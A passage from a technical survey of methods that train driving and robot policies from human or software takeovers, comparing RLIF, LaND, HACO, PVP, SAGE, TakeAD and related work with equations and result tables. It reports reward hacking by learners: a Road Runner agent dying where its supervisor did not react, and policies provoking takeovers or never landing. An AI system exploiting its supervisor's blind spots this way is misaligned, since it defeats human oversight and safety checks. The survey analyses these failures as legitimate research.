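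They therefore trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over the supervision. In Pong and Space Invaders it prevented every catastrophe. It failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as catastrophic. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat that level and score more points, and after 16 million frames it learned to do so at the very top of the screen, where the Blocker did not react. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any supervision the rate was 0.005.

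The learner had found a place where danger remained but the supervisor did not respond. A human safety driver is less likely than a small network to miss danger in this way, but drivers have blind spots too, and if dangerous driving earns the learner more reward, training pushes it toward them.

Deng and colleagues also give part of the supervision to software. Their module detects when a robot arm stops making progress and steers it back to a better position. Across five tasks, humans controlled 14.6 per cent of the steps with the module, compared with 34.3 per cent in a system without it, and the average success rate was 88 per cent rather than 81. The human share would fall even if the arm needed just as much help as before, because the module now provides some of that help, so it doesn't measure how well the learner performs alone.

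### RLIF: the takeover as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, uses no driving reward. The learner receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so its value is the negative of the expected discounted number of takeovers. The human may drive for a few steps before handing back control. Those steps enter the data with the rest, but the method does not assume that the human's actions are good.

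Luo and colleagues motivate this with the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the learner to brake hard, while the penalty can teach it to avoid such situations. They assume that people detect mistakes more easily than they correct them.

In simulation they replaced the human with two programs. One chose the corrections and could be very poor. The other, the judge, estimated how well the learner was doing and decided when to step in. The probability of a takeover was

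$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ is the program that makes the corrections, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the judge's estimate of value and $\delta$ is the shortfall the judge tolerates. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the human almost always steps in when the learner's action is clearly worse, and steps in needlessly at 5 per cent of the other steps. At ten steps a second that would be a needless takeover about every two seconds, far more than a safety driver would make. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent people well.

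The table shows results with the weakest corrections on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, making a two-legged walker move forward, and making a one-legged hopper move forward. A score of 100 equals a reference expert's performance.

| Task | Score of the correcting program | RLIF, takeovers by the judge | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
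| Walker | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

RLIF far surpassed the program that corrected it. Copying poor corrections held HG-DAgger back: on the hopper, cloning demonstrations without any corrections scored 64.8. Random takeovers gave much worse results, which supports the claim that the timing of a takeover carries information.

However, RLIF had seen good behaviour before the weak program made its first correction, because training began with 10 to 50 runs taken from expert data. It also had an excellent judge. On the walker, with the same weak corrections, the score dropped from 102.9 to 66.8 with a mediocre judge and to 33.6 with a poor one. RLIF therefore needs a good judge of driving instead of a skilled driver. The choice of algorithm also mattered. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the same kind of takeover signal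 averaged 38 on the walker across correction levels, against 104 with the original one.

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. They did not test RLIF on a car.

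### What the RLIF theorem assumes

The theorem limits how much worse the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can be than the best possible policy $\pi^*$, measured by the true task reward, which the algorithm never receives:

$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\ \le\ \min\bigl\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the human's own driving, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the standard by which the human judges. $\epsilon$ is the share of situations in which the learned policy's action differs from the human's, or the share in which it differs from the standard's, whichever is larger. The corresponding bound for DAgger has $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum.

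Suppose the best possible value on a task is 90, the human's driving is worth 78, the standard the human uses to judge when to intervene is worth 85, and the last term in each bound is 5. RLIF's policy is then at most 10 below the best, and DAgger's at most 17. Luo and colleagues conclude from bounds like these that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Comparing upper limits does not prove that for any particular task, although they construct a simple example in which both limits are reached.

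The advantage is also smaller than the formula suggests. The proof shows that the learned policy's value lies within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the human's and the standard's, so the human's and the standard's values can differ by at most twice that amount, which is 10 in the example. RLIF did best in simulation with a clumsy driver who had excellent judgement, but the theorem covers that case only if the last term is large, and then the bound is weak.

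The assumptions about the human are demanding for a safety driver:

- The human steps in with a probability above one half whenever the learner's action falls short by more than $\delta$, and with a probability below one half otherwise. A driver who reacts 0.8 seconds late often steps in when the learner is already recovering.
- The human's own driving and the standard would not themselves prompt takeovers.
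- The human judges by the whole task, including progress. A driver who steps in only when there is danger does not do this.
- The learning algorithm actually finds a policy that is optimal for the takeover signal.

Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander, which learned never to land, shows what can happen when the third assumption fails.

### LaND: predicting takeovers and planning around them

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) separates predicting takeovers from deciding what to do. A small wheeled robot with a wide-angle camera drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to.

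A network receives the current image and a planned sequence of steering commands, and estimates for each future step the probability $\hat d$ that the person will have taken over. The robot then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost,

$$C=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Bigl(\hat d_{t+h}+\alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h}-g\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps planned, $g$ is the desired heading and $\alpha$ sets how much the heading matters. It carries out the first command and plans again. Because the two terms are separate, engineers can change $\alpha$ without retraining the network, and they can check its predictions against takeovers it has not seen.

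The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and six hours, with 1,926 takeovers, about one every nine metres. Most steps contained no takeover, so Kahn and colleagues made half of the examples in each training update end in one. After a takeover, they filled the rest of the sequence with random commands and marked them all as taken over. This makes a takeover permanent in the predictor, as in the first design, where it ends the run.

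On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a takeover, compared with 13.4 metres for cloning. A third of its runs were longer than 50 metres. In another test, further training on 1.3 kilometres of pavement raised the average from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, but the researchers measured this on the same stretch they had trained on.

Kahn and colleagues also rebuilt the method of Kendall and colleagues, and their version drove only 2.0 metres. This is weak evidence about the original method, because Kendall and colleagues had not published their code and the new version learned from a fixed set of data instead of its own driving. Its reward also left out forward speed, giving only −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate the methods perfectly.

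Their premise is that a robot that avoids takeovers will also do its task. In these tests, the robot had little opportunity to avoid takeovers without doing its task. The network controlled only the steering, so the robot could not reduce its takeovers by stopping or crawling. There were also no junctions, and $\alpha$ was zero. A car that also controls its speed would need the second term, or some other reward for progress, to discourage it from standing still.

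### Vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects differ in how much trial and error they allow on a real vehicle. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained on recorded data and improves it on an uncrewed ground vehicle. Software takes the safety driver's role, predicting the vehicle's motion for each proposed command and replacing any command that would bring it too close to an obstacle.

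Their system, SOAR-Flow, keeps two accounts. It credits the driving reward to the executed action, because that is what produced the result, and charges the correction to the command that the learner proposed. If the filter steers around a parked van, the learner does not get credit for the detour. A network estimates the learner's future need for corrections,

$$P(s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma_P)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}\gamma_P^{\ell}\,\iota_{t+\ell}\right]$$

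where $\iota$ is 1 at a step that the software corrects and $\gamma_P$ is a discount factor. $P$ is 1 if the software will have to correct every step and 0 if it will correct none. The policy's training objective combines the driving reward with two penalties, one for a high $P$ and one for departing from the software's corrections.

The weight $\lambda$ of these penalties changes during training, as it would under a cap:

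$$\lambda_{n+1}=\lambda_n+\eta\,(\bar P_n-\kappa\lambda_n)$$

Here $\bar P_n$ is the smoothed average of the predicted need, $\kappa$ is a constant, and the software keeps the weight $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum. If $\bar P$ stays at 0.2 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the weight settles at 0.4. If $\bar P$ falls to 0.05, it settles at 0.1. The weight rises and falls with the need for corrections and reaches zero when that need does, whereas a multiplier that enforces a cap keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the cap. SOAR-Flow therefore enforces no particular takeover rate. It is designed to let the guidance fade so that the policy can keep improving its driving, and the software filter stays on throughout.

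The reported results are better driving and fewer corrections, both in simulation and on the vehicle. The corrections come from a program with fixed rules, so they are more prompt and consistent than a safety driver's. The protection they provide depends on how accurately the program predicts the vehicle's motion.

*Learning from Mistakes* cites the high safety risk of exploring in real environments, so its method does the trial and error in scenes that software reconstructs from takeovers.

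Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, come closest to Kendall and colleagues' experiment. They train a randomly initialized policy on a real ground vehicle with a human ready to take over, but without a reward function. Their method gives the human's action a value of 1 and the rejected action a value of −1, and learns the values of all other driving from those labels.

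## Learning values from corrections without a reward function

*From Learning to Mastery* needs no reward function because each takeover lets it compare the command the human rejected with the one they gave instead in the same situation. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the 2022 method of Li and colleagues, already used such comparisons for training. They argue that nobody can write down a reward that covers overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers. HACO therefore learns a proxy value, a score of how much the human would approve of an action, and uses it in place of the expected reward.

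### From one comparison to a value for every step

At every step under human control, training lowers the score of the learner's command and raises the score of the human's:

$$\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[I(s,a_n)\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

As before, $I$ is 1 while the human has control. Suppose the learner is about to scrape a parked van and the human steers around it. If the network scores the learner's command at 0.4 and the human's at 0.1, the step adds 0.3 to the average, and training pushes the human's score above the learner's. The term comes from conservative Q-learning, which learns from fixed recordings and keeps down the values of actions they don't support. The term only ranks the two commands and doesn't determine how far apart their scores should be.

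Most steps have no takeover and so no comparison. HACO scores them with the Bellman equation, leaving out the reward. Training pulls the score of the executed action, $Q(s_t,a_{\text{exec}})$, towards the target

$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a')-\alpha\log\pi_n(a'\mid s_{t+1})\bigr]$$

HACO used a $\gamma$ of 0.99, so if the next situation is worth 2, the current step is worth about 1.98. Driving therefore also gets a high score when it leads to situations where the learner now acts as the human would, even though nobody judged that driving.

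The term $-\alpha\log\pi_n$ is an exploration bonus with weight $\alpha$, large when the learner spreads its choices over many commands and small when it nearly always picks the same one. Li and colleagues include it because a learner that rarely reaches the situations people approve of has no high scores to pass back to earlier steps.

### The cost of a takeover

The proxy value describes the shared driving of learner and human, so a learner that maximizes it alone can profit from provoking takeovers. HACO therefore adds a cost that depends on how much the two commands differ:

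$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two commands, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the cost runs from 0 to 2. Each command is a pair of steering and acceleration values, both between −1 and 1. If the learner accelerates with (0, 0.5) and the human brakes with (0, −0.5), the cost is 2. If the learner gives (0.3, −0.4) and the human gives (0.4, −0.3), the cost is 0.04.

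This avoids penalizing the learner when the human reacts late. If the learner has already begun to steer away from a cyclist when the human takes the wheel, the two commands are similar and the cost is close to zero. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a command. If the learner brakes with (0, −0.1) and the human brakes with (0, −1), the cost is zero, although the learner's braking may be too weak to prevent a collision.

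HACO charges only the first step of a takeover, on the reasoning that the command at that step is the one the human objected to. A second network learns the expected future cost,

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

and the policy maximizes the proxy value and the exploration bonus minus this cost:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n\mid s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a_n)\bigr]$$

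The last term has no adjustable coefficient $\lambda$. The influence of takeovers depends on how large the proxy values become, and no reward fixes their scale.

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on the danger during training. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest chance per step that the human's own command leads to an unsafe state, $\kappa$ the size of the range of unsafe commands that the human would let through, and $K'$ the size of the whole range that the human tolerates. The expected discounted number of unsafe states is then at most

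$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ at 0.001 and $K'$ at 1, the limit is about 0.21. It applies to the shared driving, not to the learner alone. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which fails when the learner nearly always gives the same command. If that command falls in the narrow unsafe range that the human overlooks, failure at that step is almost certain, however small $\kappa$ is. Something similar happened when the Road Runner learner found the spot where its Blocker did not react.

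### Fifty minutes in a simulator

The main test used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and fills them with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The policy's inputs were the car's motion, directions to the destination and 240 distance readings. One person supervised training, pressing a paddle to take over and driving with a steering wheel and pedals. The policy was trained on 50 scenes and tested on another 50 without supervision.

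Li and colleagues compared HACO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave SAC a reward for progress, speed and arrival and a penalty for collisions. They also ran cloning, HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression. Safety violations were collisions with vehicles or obstacles, and success meant reaching the destination, so a drive with a collision could still succeed.

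| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Safety violations per test drive | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 0.16 | 98 |
| SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82 |
| Cloning | 36,000 | – | 1.00 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83 |

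The human drove for about 8,300 of HACO's 30,000 steps, and the whole session took about 50 minutes. SAC reached a similar success rate after more than thirty times as many steps.

Most of the gap in training collisions comes from HACO's shorter training. Per 1,000 steps, HACO's car had 1.0 collisions and SAC's had 2.8. The shorter training is still an advantage, because less driving exposes people to less danger. But even with a human ready to take over, HACO's car hit something about every 100 seconds. In testing, it collided about as often as SAC's car and about five times as often as the human driver.

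HG-DAgger and weighted regression started from a policy cloned from 30,000 steps of human driving, because policies cloned from smaller sets did not learn the basics. Li and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's 4 per cent to it not giving extra weight to the few important corrections. They ran HACO three times but the other two methods only once each, and one person took part in each experiment. The gap between 4 and 83 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 64 and 83 might be.

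Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in CARLA, where the policy saw an image of the road from above. They trained in one simulated town and tested in another. HACO trained for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning baseline, trained for 500,000. Both reached the destination in only 35 per cent of test drives, but HACO had 12 safety violations and PPO had 81. Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's cars drive conservatively.

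### The earlier version had a reward

HACO simplified Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a neural network as the supervisor, trained beforehand with a long run of reinforcement learning. Whenever this expert would have been very unlikely to choose the learner's command, software replaced it with the expert's own. The learner received a reward for progress and arrival, and a cap on expected takeovers, of the kind described earlier, limited how much it could rely on the expert.

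The usual rule adjusts the takeover penalty using only the accumulated excess of takeovers over the cap, which makes the penalty overshoot. EGPO uses a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. Without the PID controller, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 85 to 67 per cent.

After about 200,000 steps, the learner succeeded in 85 per cent of test drives, compared with 86 per cent for the expert. It averaged 0.56 collisions per drive, compared with the expert's 1.26. When the expert succeeded in only 60 or 30 per cent of drives, training was more dangerous and the learner ended up worse. Peng and colleagues also tried a human supervisor on a single map, where EGPO reached 90 per cent success in 15,000 steps.

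EGPO's success fell only to 79 per cent when the driving reward was set to zero, so takeovers and corrections gave the learner most of what it needed. HACO dropped the reward and replaced the expert network with a person. It also added the cosine cost, because a person reacts late and the network did not.

### Fixed labels instead of a ranking

The next method gave the proxy values a fixed scale. In Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which they first presented at a conference in 2023, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, label the human's command +1 and the rejected command −1:

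$$J^{\text{PV}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(s,a_n)\,\bigl(\lvert Q(s,a_h)-1\rvert^2+\lvert Q(s,a_n)+1\rvert^2\bigr)\bigr]$$

Multiplying out the squares gives twice HACO's ranking term, a constant, and the squares of the two scores, which keep the scores from growing without limit. A reward of +1 for human steps and −1 for rejected commands would be simpler, but the −1 can't be used. The Bellman equation needs the situation that follows each command, and a rejected command is never carried out, so that situation is unknown. The remaining +1 teaches the learner to drive badly so that the human takes over. In Peng and colleagues' early trials, policies trained this way learned nothing useful.

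PVP scores all other driving with the reward-free Bellman equation and has no separate takeover cost. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the step just before a takeover is worth about −0.99 while the learner would still choose the rejected command in the next situation, which discourages the learner from entering that situation. Once the learner has copied the correction, the next situation is worth +1 and the step before it about +0.99. PVP therefore stops discouraging entry into such situations once the learner can handle them, whereas HACO's takeover cost can continue to discourage it for as long as the human keeps taking over.

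Two practical changes also mattered. HACO drew its training examples from a single pool, where takeovers made up a shrinking share as they became rarer. PVP draws equal numbers of human and learner steps, as intervention-weighted regression does. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive, which takes so few steps that the policy sometimes forgot it after several demonstrations. PVP also removes the randomness from the learner's commands, because people found a jittery car tiring to supervise. In a questionnaire scored out of 5, where higher means less stress, PVP got 4.7 and HACO 2.3.

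On MetaDrive's test scenes, with a person at a keyboard, PVP reached 86 per cent success after 40,000 steps, of which the human drove 14,600. It reached 22 per cent without the Bellman term and 76 per cent with the simulator's own reward added. In CARLA it succeeded in 73 per cent of drives after 24,000 steps, compared with 60 per cent for weighted regression, 47 for HG-DAgger and 40 for HACO. It learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes. During training in MetaDrive, PVP had about 77 collisions, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger and 52 for weighted regression, although the human drove more than twice as many steps with those two methods.

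Peng and colleagues assume that the human stays attentive and always demonstrates the desired action, and they report that poor human driving worsens the results. Their method labels a correction +1 even when it is clumsy.

### Two robots and a copying term

PVP had run only in simulators and games. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved it to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They added HG-DAgger's copying objective to the policy's training, so that the policy seeks high proxy values while staying close to the human's commands. The values for continuous commands can be badly wrong for untried commands, and copying keeps the policy near ones that have been tried.

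The delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people, using only colour and depth images. In another task, both robots followed a walking person at about four metres. Each training session had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. The researchers compared the trained policies with behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, using 20 trials per test.

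| Delivery robot in the corridor | Cloning, success (%) | Corrections and proxy values, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight run without obstacles | 25 | 100 |
| Fixed obstacles | 50 | 85 |
| Walking people | 45 | 90 |
| Person suddenly appears | 60 | 100 |

The four-legged robot followed a person through a sharp turn in every trial, although its training included no sharp turns. The cloned policy failed the turn every time, and in the corridor it often left the robot stuck facing a wall.

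These are the clearest results from this line of work outside a simulator, but the robot experiments compared the new version only with behavior cloning. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the added copying term from the effect of learning from takeovers at all. In MetaDrive, where a neural network played the human, Peng and colleagues found that the new version needed less help than PVP. The robot results are also limited evidence about driving, because a delivery robot in a corridor can stop when in doubt, which is often unsafe for a car in moving traffic.

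### Applying a correction to the next half-second

HACO and PVP learn from the human's command in the situation where the human gave it. If the human steps in early, the car never reaches dangerous positions, and the data contain no example of what to do there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted positions.

Their software works out where the car will go in the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current command, and shows the path as dots on the screen. The human takes over when the path ends in a collision or off the road, and then drives for the next ten steps. The software attaches the human's command $a_h$ and the learner's rejected command $a_n$ to each of the first $L$ predicted positions $\tilde s$, as a pair in which the human's command is the better one. The policy then minimizes

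$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second part copies the human's commands where the human actually gave them. In the first part, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy ten times as likely to choose the rejected command as the human's incurs a loss of 0.81, and one with the opposite preference 0.58. There is no value network, so nothing has to spread through the Bellman equation.

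In the cyclist example, suppose the human sees the dots run into the cyclist and steers left. With $L$ at 4, the policy learns to prefer that steering at four positions up to 0.4 seconds further along the drift. At the fourth, the car is nearer the cyclist and a good driver would probably steer harder, so the label is slightly wrong. This error grows with $L$, but a small $L$ covers too few dangerous positions. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of performance that includes both errors, and in MetaDrive $L = 4$ worked best.

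With a person supervising, their method reached 76 per cent success on unseen MetaDrive scenes after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes and included 2,900 steps driven by the person. PVP reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human steps, and HACO reached 11 per cent with 6,300. When a neural network replaced the human, copying alone reached 42 per cent and the full method reached 81 per cent.

The prediction assumes that all other road users stand still, so it cannot show that a car is about to cut in. Using it in place of the simulator's forecast lowered success by only three points. All the tests ran in simulation. In a real car, the dots would have to appear on the windscreen, or the safety driver would have to look away from the road to see them.

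### The same methods in three sets of tests

One group of collaborators developed all of these methods and tested them in MetaDrive with human supervisors three times. Success rates on unseen scenes, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | HACO's tests, steering wheel, 30,000–50,000 steps | PVP's tests, keyboard, 40,000–51,000 steps | Predictive Preference Learning's tests, gamepad, 10,000 steps |
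|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4 | 5 | – |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 64 | 47 | 23 |
| HACO | 83 | 14 | 11 |
| PVP | – | 86 | 46 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | – | – | 76 |

Each new method ranked first in the tests that introduced it. HACO's fall from 83 to 14 per cent is the most striking change because HACO had 10,000 more steps in the later test. The tests used different control devices and probably different supervisors, and either difference could affect a method that compares the learner's and the human's commands at each step. Keyboard steering is abrupt, which makes the two commands look different even when both turn the car the same way.

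The low scores in the last column partly reflect the short training, and PVP was still learning at 10,000 steps. PVP ranked above HACO in both tests that included them, but the size of any one gap is less certain. A developer choosing among these methods would do better to test them with their own drivers and controls than to rely on published rates.

### When the expert may be a program

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, in which software controls when the learner hands over to an expert. The expert is a human, a set of rules or another trained policy, depending on the experiment. SAGE triggers the handover by predicting what the learner's command will lead to, whereas EGPO compared the learner's command with the expert's.

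A group of networks predicts the next situation and the probability $\hat c$ of a safety violation, along with a measure of uncertainty $\hat\sigma$. SAGE combines them into a signal that the researchers call fear, and hands over control when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$F=\beta\,\hat c+(1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma,\qquad \tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ rises towards 1 when the networks have recently predicted badly. For example, if $\hat c$ is 0.1, $\hat\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $F$ is 0.2. If $\tau$ can range from 0.1 to 0.4, it is 0.34 on a familiar road with $\rho$ at 0.2, so the learner keeps driving, and 0.16 on an unfamiliar road with $\rho$ at 0.8, so the expert takes over.

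SAGE requires a driving reward and a definition of a safety violation, both of which HACO was designed to avoid, but its penalty does not depend on anyone's decision to take over. SAGE penalizes the policy at every step for predicted danger, and when a violation occurs, it replaces all future reward with a large fixed penalty. It also trains the policy to copy the expert's driving during takeovers. The policy cannot lower the penalty just by looking calmer to a supervisor, but it can by reaching situations whose danger the networks underestimate.

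Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations, with task performance comparable to strong baseline policies. They tested on simulated routes, recorded traffic from Waymo, CARLA scenes with hidden pedestrians, and a mobile robot. One weakness is that the uncertainty measure, $\hat\sigma$, averages the spread that each network predicts for its own output. If all the networks are confident but disagree with each other, $\hat\sigma$ stays low and does not trigger a call to the expert.

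## Training on takeovers from cars already in use

In HACO, PVP and similar methods, one person supervises one learner, and the policy changes within minutes of a correction. Cars already in use run a finished version of the software, which does not change when a driver takes over. Each car records its takeovers, and engineers collect the recordings and adjust the model offline, without any new driving. Developers call this post-training.

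Working offline removes the quick feedback that DAgger relies on. If the adjusted model makes a new mistake, nobody corrects it until the next version is on the road. The model also drives well most of the time, and training it on failures can make its ordinary driving worse. The takeovers come from many drivers, who may act late or for reasons unrelated to safety.

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 deal with these problems, but only one of them used takeovers by people.

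| Work | Who took over | Takeover data | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TakeAD* | A program in the simulator CARLA | 5,800 to 8,600 samples in each of five rounds | Simulated; the car's actions change the scene |
| *Learning from Mistakes* | The same program | About 50,000 samples in each of three rounds | Simulated; the car's actions change the scene |
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers in production cars | 11,162 segments of one minute | Rebuilt from recordings; the car's actions change its own position and view, but other traffic repeats its recorded movements |

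*TakeAD* attributes the scarcity of academic work on the subject to a lack of public takeover data. In place of a human driver, it uses PDM-Lite, a program that follows fixed rules and reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator. PDM-Lite completed 83 per cent of the test routes on time and without a violation. Results obtained with it show what a model can gain from prompt and competent takeovers, which human drivers do not always provide.

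### The car's plan as the rejected option

The driving model in *TakeAD* chooses among 4,096 possible paths and, separately, among a few settings of throttle, brake and steering. PDM-Lite runs alongside and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount. In each round, the model copies these corrections along with its original demonstrations and then trains on preferences. For each takeover sample, the expert's choice $y_h$ is the preferred option, the model's most probable choice $y_n$ is the rejected one, and the loss is

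$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(y_h)-\beta\log\pi(y_n)-m\bigr)+\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and the margin $m$ are both 0.1. The last term is a constant that makes the loss zero once the expert's choice is the model's most probable one. Predictive Preference Learning uses a similar loss on predicted positions.

Suppose a car plans to keep its speed past a bus at a stop, and the driver takes over, slows down and moves out. The model had given its own plan a probability of 0.5 and the driver's path 0.05, so the loss is 0.13. Once training has raised the probability of the driver's path to 0.2 and lowered that of the plan to 0.4, the loss is 0.04. When the driver's path becomes the most probable, the loss is zero and this takeover has no further effect on training.

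The calculation assumes that the driver's path was better than the plan, so if the driver took over to stop for petrol, the loss teaches the car to prefer turning into the petrol station. The calculation also assumes that the plan was at fault at the moment of comparison, although a car whose driver reacted late may already have been planning to brake. The loss ignores how bad the plan was, so a near-collision and a slightly uncomfortable bend with the same probabilities count equally. PDM-Lite avoids the first two problems better than a person would, but its steering rule still counts a large disagreement as a fault, even when there are two safe ways round an obstacle.

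The tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. After the first round, copying and preferences together did better than either alone:

| Training in the first round | Driving score | Routes completed without violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Copying corrections | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| Preferences | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Copying, then preferences | 65.9 | 34.9 |

Further rounds raised the driving score to 71.4 and the success rate to 40.8 per cent, but the gains levelled off after the fourth round. *TakeAD* attributes the plateau to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights as objects but does not recognize their colour. Without that information, the model would not benefit from more takeovers at junctions.

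### A written warning for the second before the takeover

In *TakeAD*, as in HG-DAgger, the corrections cover only the time after the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* also trains on the second before the takeover. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in a camera image and produces a short text about what the car should do and why, then a path conditioned on that text.

PDM-Lite takes over in three cases: when the model has failed to slow behind another vehicle for half a second, when a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, and when the car is stuck in dense traffic because it missed its chances to change lane. It then drives for 2.5 seconds. Software rewrites the text labels to fit the cause. For emergency braking, an instruction to decelerate and stay behind a vehicle becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". The second before the takeover gets the same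 kind of label. The loss for one sample is

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+(1-m)\,L_{\text{path}}$$

where $m$ is now 1 for samples from before the takeover and 0 for all others. The early samples therefore train only the text, and the method relies on the model's paths following its text.

Four out of five training samples came from the model's original 3.1 million frames, to preserve what it had already learned. Larger shares of takeover data gave lower driving scores, and training on takeover data alone gave the lowest.

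A second stage applies reinforcement learning to two-second scenes rebuilt from the takeovers, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. At each step, the model loses one point for each metre between its car and the expert's path, and 30 more if the car overlaps another road user. The takeover itself carries no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five steps a second, the model loses about 7 points for staying one metre from the expert's path throughout, and about 18 for a single step of overlap after one second. The model produces eight outputs for each scene, and training makes the better ones more likely.

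Over three rounds, the driving score on the Bench2Drive routes rose from 84.8 to 89.7 and the success rate from 64.8 to 73.7 per cent. In the first round, corrections alone accounted for most of the gain in success rate. The written warnings mainly lengthened the average time to collision, from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, and the reinforcement learning added about 0.2 seconds. The car's speed relative to other traffic did not fall over the three rounds, so the longer times to collision did not come from driving more slowly. But the average time to collision covers every road user ahead within 100 metres that the car was closing on, and it may hide a few very close encounters.

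Training on takeovers of stuck cars addressed a fault that a collision penalty cannot correct. The starting model relied on a rule that pushed the car forward after a long stop. When the researchers switched this rule off, the trained model scored 86.4, compared with 79.2 for the starting model, and ran out of time on fewer routes.

### Real takeovers, with the correction moved earlier

Ren and colleagues worked with a model with about 140 million parameters that was already running on production cars. Ten times a second, it produces 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and picks one. Whenever the driver takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. After filtering, about four million usable frames remained.

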